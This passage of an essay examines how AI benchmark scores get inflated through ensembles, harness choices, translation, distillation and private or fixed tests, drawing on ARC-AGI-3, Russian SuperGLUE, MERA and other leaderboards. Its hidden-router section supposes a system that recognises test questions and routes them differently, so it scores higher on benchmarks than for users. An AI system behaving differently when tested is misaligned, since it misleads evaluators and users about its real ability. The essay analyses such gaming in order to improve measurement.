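Both tables put Opus 5 first. But a reader who took the Opus score from Anthropic's table and the Sol score from Meta's would conclude that Sol was ahead by almost 20 points. Marie attributes the gap to some mixture of differences in benchmark version, tools, budgets and scoring.

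A weak baseline makes a combined entry's improvement look larger than it is, as probably happened in OpenRouter's first Fusion test. A team that combines models has little reason to spend weeks tuning each one on its own, since that can only make the combination look less impressive.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two setups

The order can also reverse when nothing has been combined. ARC-AGI-3 tests a system on simple turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal, and scores it by how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the provider adapter, made for OpenAI's models, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long conversations.

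| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The adapter was better and cheaper at each of these levels. Constantin adds that it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above the best standard result. Where both setups solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast. A likely reason is that, with the adapter, the model can keep using a rule it worked out on an earlier move instead of reconstructing it from notes.

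OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score. Compared with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, that looks like a 92-point improvement. With both models on the standard harness, the improvement was 55 points, which is still very large. The other 37 points came with the change of setup.

By November, which model came first depended on the setup. OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2% for the same model.

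| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | no score given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 to 11 points below Fable 5.2, but comparing each company's best score would put it about 20 points ahead. Without an adapter score for Fable 5.2, we can't say which model would score higher if every company used its preferred setup.

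The 29.7-point difference comes from the harness. A single model chose every move in both setups, and no answers were merged, so the difference is not lift. A rule against ensembles would therefore leave a large source of distortion untouched. The standard harness is not obviously fairer. It treats all models alike, but it may leave out memory that some models' paying customers would get.

Another ARC-AGI-3 result does combine runs. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness called Schema, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and plans with it. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games, replayed any game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score, which gave a result of 98.98%. A similar procedure with GPT-5.6 Sol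 at two effort levels reached 95.35%. Without Schema, Sol had scored 13.33% on the same games.

A user would not get all of that gain, because the replay rule uses information from the benchmark to decide when to try again. Someone playing a new game would know whether the system had finished it, but not how its number of moves compared with a typical person's, which the score depends on. But replaying a few games can hardly explain a rise from 13% to 95%, so the people who built the harness probably deserve most of the credit.

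### Costs that users bear

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, use economics to explain why leaderboards reward entries that few people would want to run. They treat both a leaderboard and its readers as consumers of models, and ask what each gains from a better one. In simplified form:

leaderboard utility = f(rank)

user utility = g(accuracy, cost, speed, robustness, …)

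The function f never falls as rank improves, and it doesn't depend on how much time or money a system takes to run. A user's utility also rises with accuracy, but it falls with every extra second or dollar, so f and the user's utility can move in opposite directions.

Suppose an entrant's best model is second on a leaderboard with 90.0%, behind a rival with 90.3%. Combining five models of similar price raises the score to 90.5% and puts the entrant first. The leaderboard shows only the gain, but a user would pay about five times as much for one more right answer in every 200 questions. That might be worthwhile for a hospital, but almost certainly not for a company sorting customer emails.

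Utility based on rank also rises in steps. In an example from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, a simple word-counting model gets 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and the leading model 92%. A light model with 85% accuracy would suit many users, but it can't take first place, so the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build it. But improving from 92.0% to 92.1% can matter a great deal to an entrant if it moves them past a team with 92.05%.

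The theory explains incentives better than it predicts what people build. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves mention DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its performance. Developers had good commercial reasons to build it without any reward from a leaderboard. The same reasons discourage expensive ensembles once a company has to pay for them, as Netflix's decision not to deploy its prize-winning ensemble suggests.

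### Comparing at equal cost

Lift as defined so far compares a combined entry with its best underlying model, however little that model spent. A stricter version gives both sides the same budget:

cost-matched lift(C) = S(C) − the best score any one of its models can reach for no more than C costs

If an ensemble makes six calls, researchers could compare it with one of its models called six times, with a vote among the answers. Any gain over that baseline is better evidence that the models complement one another than a gain over a single call.

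Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, showed how much such a comparison can change. They took three elaborate programming agents, called LDB, LATS and Reflexion, which had reported high scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding problems. These agents criticise their own code, trace errors or search through many possible solutions. The researchers compared them with three much simpler strategies:

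- Retry calls the model again, up to five times, if its program fails the example tests that come with the problem.
- Warming does the same, but makes the model's output slightly more random on each attempt.
- Escalation begins with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one only after a failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than the version of LDB that used GPT-3.5, at less than half the cost. The designers had compared their agents mainly with a single call to a model, so readers could easily mistake a gain from extra attempts for a gain from the agents' design.

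Retrying works unusually well on HumanEval because each problem comes with tests that reveal many wrong answers. Without such a check, a system that calls the model five times still has to choose between five answers. The models are also old, but the reasoning applies to any combined entry, including those from Zoom and Sakana AI, that competes with single runs.

Kapoor and colleagues also tried to lower cost directly. On HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, they tuned a system for both cost and accuracy, not accuracy alone. This cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama 3 70B at similar accuracy, an improvement that a leaderboard ranked by accuracy would not have shown.

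Matching costs is hard because prices change, some companies discount their own models, and a user waiting for a reply may care more about speed than price. Plotting accuracy against cost avoids choosing a single budget. An entry is worth considering if no other entry is both cheaper and at least as accurate. A system with 83% accuracy at $9 fails this test if another offers 84% at $5, but passes if the only more accurate one costs $20.

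### The case for ranking systems

One argument for combined entries is that nobody uses a bare model. Customers buy a service with prompts, memory, filters and tools, and they are right to ask how well the whole service works. On ARC-AGI-3, a customer whose software preserves the model's reasoning would learn more from GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% than from its 70.3%. Testing every model in the same plain harness can mean comparing setups that nobody would choose.

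Compound systems can also be cheaper. Escalation, which is a combined entry, beat a more expensive agent, and Lee's look-up table beat the best single model at less than half the price. A leaderboard limited to single models would leave out these options, and people who could save money with them would not see them there.

A "single model" is hard to define. Google's Deep Think mode, introduced in 2025, explores several lines of thought in parallel before it answers, but users see one name and one reply. Many large models also contain a router that sends each token through only some of the model's parts. If a company may sample its model many times behind the interface, it seems arbitrary to object when an outside team does so openly.

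Testing only plain setups can also make people underestimate AI. By July 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. With Schema, the same model scored over 95% that month, though this was on the easier public games and Schema's makers measured it themselves. A regulator or safety team that needed to know what existing models could be made to do would have learned very little from the 7.8% score.

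These arguments show that combining is legitimate and that system scores are worth publishing, but a system score is still not good evidence about a model. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works still needs the model tested alone, or with the same additions as the models it is compared with. The appeal to users is also weak when users can't get the system, which may be true of the one that set Zoom's record.

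If a company's single model secretly makes sixteen internal attempts at each question, its score has the same problem as a maj@16 score, and the honest remedy is for the company to disclose the sampling.

### A test for gaming

Whether a gain deserves to be called gaming depends on four questions:

- **Disclosure:** has the entrant named the models, the number of runs, and any translation or selection?
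- **Matched cost:** does the entry still win if its best underlying model may spend as much on each question?
- **Transfer:** does the gain hold on new questions that nobody used to build or tune the entry?
- **The claim:** what do the entrant and the leaderboard tell readers that the score measures?

How much the other questions matter depends on what is being claimed. Someone who claims that a system answers Russian questions accurately needs evidence that its accuracy carries over beyond the benchmark, but can ignore cost. A claim that the system is good value also depends on cost. A score gain from combining systems doesn't support a claim that one model is better than another, even if the combination is cheap and reliable.

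Disclosure matters because it changes what readers think the score measures. A gain becomes gaming when it doesn't support the claim being made and readers lack the information to discount it. This definition doesn't require bad intentions, which outsiders can rarely establish. The same score will sometimes count as gaming under one claim but not another, because a headline can claim more than the entrant did.

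### A disclosed ensemble

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe an entry for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. Their program, AlexNot, uses hand-designed rules and search, with no neural network. They combined it with NVARC, the neural entry that had won the previous year's contest, and the combined entry scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

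Faisal gives NVARC's winning score of 24.03% as the previous year's best. That suggests a gain of roughly 7.5 points for AlexNot, although the two scores may come from different sets of hidden puzzles. AlexNot takes about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle and costs almost nothing to run, so extra compute probably doesn't explain the gain. Entrants couldn't see the puzzles' answers, which is some evidence that the gain would carry over to new puzzles.

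Case and Danger name both parts of their combined entry and claim only that the two approaches work better together than either does alone. The 31.53% score supports that claim, and reporting it this way isn't gaming. Presenting it as AlexNot's own result would be gaming, since AlexNot alone scored 13.33% on the public puzzles.

FINAL-Bench's 100 on AIME is harder to defend. VIDRAFT has published both the voting method and the average, so readers can still make a fair comparison. But the leaderboard presents the 100 as a model's score, alongside scores that were probably achieved without voting. The problem is mainly the listing, and anyone who quotes the 100 without the method repeats it.

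### A hidden router

Suppose a service has a strong model that gets 90% of questions right and a cheap one that gets 70%. Its router has learned to send difficult, exam-like questions to the strong model. Benchmark questions look like that, so 95% of them go to the strong model, compared with 20% of ordinary users' questions. If each model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, then:

benchmark: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.89

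ordinary use: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.74

The benchmark score is 15 points higher than what users get, although nobody has trained on the test or seen an answer. The routing may be legitimate too, since a good router saves the strong model for hard questions, and the cheap model may answer everyday questions just as well if they are easier. But an outsider can't distinguish such a router from one that has learned to recognise tests, and the company can change the routing the day after the test.

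A hidden router fails on disclosure, and usually nobody can check its cost or whether its gains transfer. If the company advertises the score as that of one model, this is gaming by the definition above. If it advertises a service, whether this is gaming depends on whether users get the same accuracy on their own questions. Sakana AI keeps Fugu's choice of models secret but says that it is selling a combination. Anthropic announced Fable 5's fallback and how often it operates, so that router isn't hidden, though a leaderboard that lists only "Fable 5" can hide it from readers.

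### An ensemble distilled into one model

In distillation, developers train one model to imitate the answers of another model or an ensemble. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) tested this on speech recognition in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A single model identified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and an ensemble of ten reached 61.1%. A new model trained to imitate the ensemble reached 60.8%, keeping most of the gain while needing a tenth of the computation to run.

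This model really is better than the first one. Its score is fair evidence about a single model, and it needs only one run per question, so the objection to combined entries no longer applies. The developers spent more on training, which matters if they claim to have found a more efficient method. They would also mislead people if they claimed to have built it without help from other models.

In a recent example with a single model as the teacher, Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel an old collection of training sentences, then retrained three older systems without changing their designs. Accuracy rose by several points on tests that the relabelling had not touched. They also trained a small model of their own, which scored 87.4 on one such test and costs about $0.13 per million questions to run. It scored 90.5 on their corrected test, but they treat this result only as confirmation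 because GPT-5.5 had also helped decide which of that test's labels to correct.

Distillation can become gaming, because an entrant could run an ensemble on the downloaded test questions and train one model on the ensemble's answers. That model would then reproduce much of the ensemble's score on that test in a single run, with little compute. It would not improve as much elsewhere, but only new questions would reveal this.

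### A translated test

An entry that translates Russian questions into English and gives them to an English model may serve its users very well. Its cost is often competitive, since it needs one translation and one answer. But gains on a test translated from English may not carry over to questions originally written in Russian, so a developer who wants to claim good performance in Russian should test the system on such questions.

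A gain that passes such a test is genuine if the developer explains the method and claims only that the system answers Russian questions. However, the gain is not evidence that Russian language models have improved, and presenting it that way on a leaderboard misleads readers.

Golden Transformer falls between these cases. Its scores may well reflect a useful system, and a news site that only wanted its Russian questions answered would have had no reason to object. But Fenogenova and colleagues want to know how well models understand Russian, and they can learn little about any one model from an unexplained mixture of translation and ensembling. For their purpose, it is defensible to call the entry "benchmark hacking".

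## How far benchmark design can limit these gains

After complaining about Golden Transformer's methods, Fenogenova and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they expected people to create complex benchmarks faster than others could hack them, if the benchmarks "strictly evaluate the modelling of the language" and separate it from the other abilities that people express through language. There are now five years of evidence to test this forecast against.

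The condition in the forecast matters because no single measure stops every technique. The table lists the main options and what each one costs.

| Measure | What it can limit | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or private test items | Contamination, tuning to old answers | Ensembles, translation, meta-classifiers | Outsiders can't check the items, and old scores stop being comparable |
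| Fixed harness | Prompt tuning, retries, voting over runs | Anything packed inside what the harness treats as one model | The harness may suit some models badly |
| Code submission under compute limits | Large ensembles, calls to outside services | Small ensembles | Models sold only through an API can't enter |
| Published cost and speed | The appeal of expensive combinations | The gain itself | Someone has to measure every entry, and prices change |
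| Limits on feedback | Fitting weights to test scores | Weights learned from training data | Honest developers also learn less |
| Tasks that don't survive translation | Translate-test | Ensembles of models that know the language | Narrow tests that need expert labels |
| A separate track for single models | Openly combined entries | Hidden sampling and routing | Someone has to define a single model |

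### New questions for RUSSE and DaNetQA

The changes in Russian SuperGLUE 1.1 were close to an experiment on the first of these measures. On the original version of RUSSE, the word-sense task, the multilingual model mBART scored almost 99%, while people scored 75%. Fenogenova and colleagues suspected a leak, because they had converted a test set that was already public. They replaced it with 18,892 new items, built from sentences on 2020 news sites, and labelled the answers by hand. On the new test, the best model scored 72.9% and people scored 80.5%.

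The new test was evidently no harder for people, so a leak is the most likely reason for the 26-point drop. The comparison is inexact, though, because the 72.9% is RuBERT conversational's score, and mBART is missing from the new leaderboard.

DaNetQA, the task with yes-or-no questions, had a different fault. About 80% of the original answers were "yes", and the models' best score was also about 80%, so they may have done no better than a program that always answered "yes". The organisers increased the test from 295 questions to 805 and made half the answers "yes" and half "no". The best single model then scored 65.7%, about 14 points below the old best score but almost 16 points above what a constant answer would score on the new test.

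Golden Transformer scored 91.7% on the same new questions, 26 points above the best single model and level with people. It must have been run on the new tests, since its RUSSE score matches what a constant answer would get on the new set. Replacing the questions therefore addressed leakage and unevenly distributed answers but did not limit the gains from combining models, which don't depend on having seen old answers.

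Version 1.1 also made combining models slightly easier. Entrants could now get a score for a single task, and could download and edit their earlier submissions. Someone with four models could test each one on every task and then combine the best files into one submission. But removing these features would make it harder for a developer to fix one weak task.

Renewing the benchmark took a lot of work. The organisers had to measure every baseline again, pay people to retake two of the tests and ask all participants to resubmit.

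### Private tests

A private test set should lower the scores of entries that depend on having seen the questions, without removing other gains. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives a small example, in which ARC Prize ran several systems on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of its benchmark, and on a new "semi-private" set. icecuber, which won a 2020 contest, scored 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the semi-private ones. Part of that drop is probably due to difficulty, because the public puzzles are easier and Claude 3.5 also fell, from 21% to 14%.

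Ryan Greenblatt's system has a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle. It scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the hidden ones, where GPT-4o scored 5% as a baseline. Hiding the puzzles therefore didn't remove whatever the system gained from repeated sampling. The run cost $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

The set is only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to companies' servers to test commercial models. ARC Prize requires those companies to agree not to keep the data, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap may mean the hidden puzzles have leaked.

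In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of its index that comes from private, held-out tests to 40%, saying it wanted to prevent gaming. In October, it raised the share to 60%, a figure that includes tests with public questions but hidden answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The gap between the best open-weight model (one whose parameters people can download) and the best model overall grew from 3 points to 12 in the October version. A real difference in ability on harder tasks would explain the wider gap at least as well as past gaming of the public tests by open-model developers. The index replaced several tests with harder ones at the same time, and Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which its methodology marks as private.

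Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes OpenAI's July 2026 audit of the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. Five engineers reviewed each task that the audit had flagged, and about 30% of the public tasks turned out to be broken, which only their owner could have discovered if the tasks had been private. OpenAI then withdrew its five-month-old advice to use the benchmark.

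Ganhotra is more worried about benchmarks that companies keep private. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, but gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't describe what the test contained. Such a test may be free of contamination, but nobody outside the company can confirm that or repeat the measurement.

Publishing a matched sample reduces the problem. Artificial Analysis did this for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, choosing public questions on which models score about the same as on the private ones. Researchers can see what kind of questions the test contains and try their own systems on the sample, but they still have to trust the company about the private questions.

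### Speed, memory and compute limits

Fenogenova and colleagues also connected Russian SuperGLUE to MOROCCO, a framework that measures a model's speed and memory use. Entrants pack their whole system, with everything it needs to run, into a Docker container. The organisers run the container in isolation on one processor and one NVIDIA V100 graphics card, with limits on time and memory.

MOROCCO measures memory by giving the container one record, such as a single question, and noting the peak use of the card's memory. For speed, it runs N = 2,000 records and subtracts the time the model takes to start:

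throughput = N / (T_N − T_init)

T_N is the total time and T_init is the time for a run with one record. If the full run of 2,000 records takes 60 seconds and the short one takes 20, the throughput is 2,000 / (60 − 20) = 50 records a second. MOROCCO repeats each measurement five times and keeps the median.

Buyers can use speed and memory figures to judge what an entry needs to run, but not to determine whether it is an ensemble. On TERRa, RuBERT plain handled 297 records a second with 2.39 GB of memory, while the larger RuGPT3Large handled 61 with 7.5 GB. An ensemble that ran five models like RuBERT plain one after another and took a vote would handle about 59 records a second, and would need about 12 GB if all five stayed loaded. It would run about as fast as RuGPT3Large, so a slow entry could be either one big model or five small ones.

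The speed and memory table has no figures for the three best machine entries, Golden Transformer, RuGPT3XL and MT5 Large. Submitting a container was optional, so the blank cells aren't evidence that the Golden Transformer team had something to hide. Fenogenova and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the best Russian models are also the fastest, which the table can't support for the top of the leaderboard.

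The organisers would have learned much more from a compulsory container, since they could have opened it and counted the models. Isolating the container should also prevent an entry from calling an online translation service, although an entrant could include a translation model in the container. But a company that sells its model only through an API can't put it in a container, so the leaderboard would lose some of the strongest models.

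ARC Prize's contests on Kaggle go further by making the limit compulsory. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, contest entries get a compute budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle. Greenblatt's $40,000 run would not have qualified, but the combination of AlexNot and NVARC did enter the ARC-AGI-2 contest. A tight budget therefore excludes expensive combinations but allows cheap ones, which is arguably what a user would want.

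Outside the contests, ARC Prize caps the cost of each test run at $10,000. But its GPT-6 Astra tests on ARC-AGI-3 cost up to $48,090, so it must either make exceptions or calculate cost differently when applying the cap.

Reporting costs is less restrictive than capping them. The community leaderboard lists a coding agent called baseline1 at 99.0% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for $400, and DreamTeam, a system of six cooperating agents, at 38.1% for $18,000. Both teams reported their own scores, and baseline1 came out two months after DreamTeam, so it may have used a better model. Even so, readers can see that DreamTeam's extra agents and higher spending didn't produce a better score.

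Artificial Analysis reports both score and cost per task for single models. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led its index with 58 points at $10.04 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol came third with 55 points at $1.27. A reader who sees both figures may well prefer GPT-6.1 Sol.

### RuCoLA and the limits of translation

Translation needs a different defence, because entrants can translate private questions as easily as public ones. The best protection is a task whose answer depends on the Russian wording. *RuCoLA* (Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to the benchmark that the forecast described. Systems must decide whether each of its 13,445 sentences is grammatically acceptable Russian.

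About 9,800 of the sentences come from linguistics books, papers and exam materials. One, about the sound of hooves becoming louder, uses *zvonchee*, a wrongly formed comparative that an English translation would normally correct. The other 3,600 sentences are the output of translation and paraphrasing programs. Some of these are nonsense, such as one that means "Luke stops luck from doing this", and would usually still be nonsense in English translation.

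Mikhailov and colleagues trained multilingual models on English or Italian acceptability data and ran them on the Russian sentences, but didn't test translate-test directly. On the sentences from linguistics sources, these models did as badly as a simple word-counting classifier trained on Russian, but on the machine-made sentences they did about as well as models trained on Russian data.

The machine-made sentences make up about 65% of the hidden test. Knowledge from other languages therefore seems to help little on a third of RuCoLA and quite a lot on the rest. A benchmark designed to keep out translation would have to report the two parts separately, as the paper does.

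The best single model, ruRoBERTa, had a Matthews correlation of 0.54 with the correct answers, against 0.63 for people. Most of this gap came from the machine-generated sentences. On the sentences from linguistics sources, ruRoBERTa was right 83.5% of the time and people 83.6%, although ruRoBERTa was much worse at spotting wrongly formed words. People often disagree with linguists about what is acceptable, so the part of the test that resists translation best already left little room for improvement over the best model when the test was released.

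RuCoLA keeps its test answers private, but the paper sets no rule against ensembles, so an entrant could combine ruRoBERTa with RemBERT, the second-best model at 0.44.

The human score is also a combined result. Sixteen students of linguistics and philology judged the sentences, and the researchers merged their votes with a method that accounts for each person's reliability. Comparing one model with a panel of people is a little unfair to the model, just as comparing it with an ensemble is.

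### MERA's fixed harness

MERA, the other main successor to Russian SuperGLUE, controls how entrants run their models. *MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) describes 21 tasks, 17 of which count towards the overall score. The organisers wrote between 3 and 12 prompts for most tasks and assigned one to each question in advance. They also fixed the solved examples that a model sees. Entrants run the organisers' code and upload the files it produces.

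MERA's rules forbid training on the benchmark's data, and the test answers are private. Before an entrant can publish a score, experts examine the log files to check that the result is reproducible. Entrants are instructed to add their model to the code and change nothing else, although developers of instruction-tuned models may supply their own system prompt. MERA's newer benchmark for programming also bans changes to the prompts, settings and examples.

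These rules prevent many of these gains. An entrant can't write a special prompt for each task, and would have to change the code to take sixteen answers and vote on them. For classification and multiple-choice tasks, the code compares the probabilities a model gives each possible answer, so the entry has to expose those probabilities. That makes it hard to enter a loose collection of commercial services.

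The published rules forbid changes to the harness code but don't mention ensembles, so combining models is still possible. A programmer could write a wrapper that averages the probabilities of three models, and the harness would treat it as one model. The log check might reveal this, but it is meant to confirm that results can be repeated, which is also true of an ensemble's results.

The harness in the first version of MERA also excluded ChatGPT and GPT-4, which developers were keen to compare, because neither provided the necessary probabilities. Of the 19 models tested, Mistral did best, scoring 40.0 overall. Human answers, decided by majority vote, scored 88.7, and random guessing scored 20.5.

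Mistral, a multilingual model, came first on MERA, followed by four other models that weren't built specifically for Russian. The best Russian-only model, ruGPT-3.5, scored 20.8, hardly better than guessing. Half of Mistral's lead over it comes from three arithmetic tasks. On the simplest of these, Mistral scored 95.0% and ruGPT-3.5 scored 2.9%. MERA tests general ability in Russian, as intended. But the forecast called for benchmarks that separate language from other abilities, and MERA combines them in one score.

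### Common harnesses and separate tables

Other leaderboards use a fixed harness to make comparisons between models fairer. SWE-bench has a "bash only" comparison, in which every model uses the same small agent and acts only by typing commands. This removes the large differences between scaffolds that Liu and colleagues found among ordinary submissions. Artificial Analysis runs some of its tests in its own harness, Stirrup.

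Running models in the same harness gives a fair comparison only if the settings also match. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on Artificial Analysis' October index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much. The 23-point difference is larger than what most entries gain by combining systems, so a leaderboard that banned ensembles but didn't state the effort level would have omitted the more important information.

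ARC Prize handles this by labelling results with the effort level and the harness. It also publishes a verified table, for which it runs the tests itself, and a community table, which is open to anyone with a general-purpose, reproducible system. Most community scores are self-reported results on public tasks.

An exceptional system from the community table can move to the verified one, however many models or attempts it uses, if its code is open source and ARC Prize can rerun it. The code must run from a Kaggle notebook in under 12 hours, and the public and hidden scores must agree within 3 points for ARC-AGI-2 and within 15 for ARC-AGI-3. Verification therefore shows that a score is real, but readers need the table's labels to learn what kind of system earned it, such as a single model or a combined entry.

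ARC Prize's labels for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 results come close to a single-model track. ARC Prize gives a commercial model each puzzle and receives an answer, without adding tools or an agent. The chart on its site separates plain language models from reasoning systems and contest entries. But ARC Prize can't see whether a company samples its model several times behind the interface. Outsiders can check this only for open models.

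ARC Prize generally accepts commercial APIs only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, a rule it sees as protection against models built for the benchmark. The rule also makes it harder for a small company with an honest result to get onto the verified table. ARC Prize reports a single run without averaging, so luck can affect how models with close scores rank.

### Limiting feedback

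Leaderboards can also restrict what entrants learn from their own scores. The Ladder does this by publishing only clear improvements. ARC Prize uses a simpler rule. In its 2025 competition, the live leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private puzzles, but prizes depended on scores on a separate private set (ARC Prize, 2025). The organisers used that set once, after the contest closed.

Ranking final entries on a hidden test set removes most of the reward for fitting weights to leaderboard feedback. It doesn't affect a meta-classifier that learned its weights from published training data. As the Netflix Prize showed, an ensemble can keep nearly all of its gain on a final hidden set. The rule also suits contests better than permanent leaderboards, because a hidden set that organisers use every week soon stops being a fresh test.

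MERA gives entrants more feedback. Its server returns scores within minutes and keeps them private until the entrant asks to publish, so a team can test several variants and show only the best one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets stricter conditions for models that Arena tests before release. The developer must publicly announce that the model will be available within two weeks of the score's publication. This rule would keep out a research system that customers can't use. Arena also waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a public model, which reduces the effect of luck.

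### Changing how the scores are averaged

Benchmark designers can also choose how to combine task scores into one ranking. Gordienko and colleagues asked how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train a given model on to put it first. They treat each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training on a dataset resembles bribing a voter to rank one candidate higher.

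With an ordinary average, the answer is easy to calculate. Let m be the number of tasks, Δ the model's distance behind the leader, and G₁, G₂ and so on the points it could gain on each task, from largest to smallest. The developer needs the smallest k for which:

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ

RuGPT3XL's average score over nine tasks was 0.143 below Golden Transformer's, so it needed about 1.29 more points in total to catch up. A perfect score would have added 0.904 on LiDiRus and 0.640 on RCB, so cheating on those two tasks would have been enough to put it first among the machine entries.

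Mean win rate makes this much harder. It replaces a model's score on each task with the share of models it equals or beats, then averages those shares across tasks. Gordienko and colleagues compared four rules using 22 models on MMLU, a set of 57 subject tests, and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of datasets that the median model would need.

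| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each rival on half or more of the tasks. The researchers also prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every case quickly. This gives limited protection, since they solved both real examples exactly with standard software.

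The analysis considers developers who train on test data, not those who use ensembles. It assumes that a developer has to corrupt the datasets one by one, and that each one adds to the effort and the risk of being caught. A team can apply an ensemble to all 57 subjects at once without breaking any rule, so these figures don't measure how well a benchmark resists ensembling.

The choice of rule can still affect where such an entry ranks. Among the twelve machine entries on the 2021 Russian leaderboard, ranking by mean win rate would have put RuBERT plain first with 0.79. Golden Transformer would have dropped from first to second with 0.75 because it did so badly on three tasks. But if its team had answered "false" throughout RWSD, it would have reached 0.85 and stayed first. The rule penalises entries that neglect a task, but a careful team can easily fix that.

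Another drawback of mean win rate is that adding a third model can change the order of two others. Partly for this reason, HELM, a large collection of language-model tests that began with mean win rate, used average scores for its 2025 Capabilities leaderboard. Gordienko and colleagues also assume the best case for a cheating developer, in which training on a dataset produces a perfect score and never makes the model worse elsewhere.

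### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail" as a rule for coding benchmarks. Each score should come with the tests' unstated requirements, the checks for leaks, and the results of any audit of the tasks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, readers should also get a separate score for that part. The same rule should apply to companies' internal tests.

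Labels for individual tasks would have helped with SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped recommending in February 2026 because of faulty tests and leaked solutions. OpenAI published its findings without such labels, so nobody else could recalculate old scores with the bad tasks removed.

However, these records describe only the benchmark, and an unexplained ensemble can still lead the leaderboard of a perfectly audited test. Readers would also need a record for each entry that lists its models, the number of runs, any translation and the cost. The most useful addition would be the score of the entry's best single model, which would let readers calculate how much the full system gained over it.

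Organisers could collect this information with little extra work. Russian SuperGLUE 1.1 already verified submissions before publishing them and told entrants why any were rejected. It could also have required Golden Transformer's team to list the models in the ensemble. Some companies would refuse, as Sakana AI refuses to disclose which models it uses for each request. Organisers would then have to leave those systems off the leaderboard or list them with incomplete descriptions.

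### Testing the forecast

Early results went against the forecast. Golden Transformer appears in only one of the two copies of the leaderboard in the Russian SuperGLUE 1.1 paper, so the entry probably arrived while Fenogenova and colleagues were still writing. A combined entry matched human performance on the new DaNetQA questions almost as soon as they came into use.

Models took longer to match humans on RUSSE, but by September 2023 the single model FRED-T5-XL had scored 81.7%, just above the human 80.5%. RuCoLA seems to have stayed difficult no longer than RUSSE, since the 2024 MERA paper describes the best scores on it as close to human results. The top score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to Ganhotra.

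Organisers also update their benchmarks faster than before. Artificial Analysis announced major revisions of its index in June, September and October 2026, and said in September that it was hurrying to keep up with new models. MERA's *Find a benchmark* lists a programming benchmark with regularly updated tasks, added in 2025, and a reasoning benchmark added in July 2026. Even so, Lambert (2026) thinks that developers have a clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for making meaningful benchmarks (*Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*).

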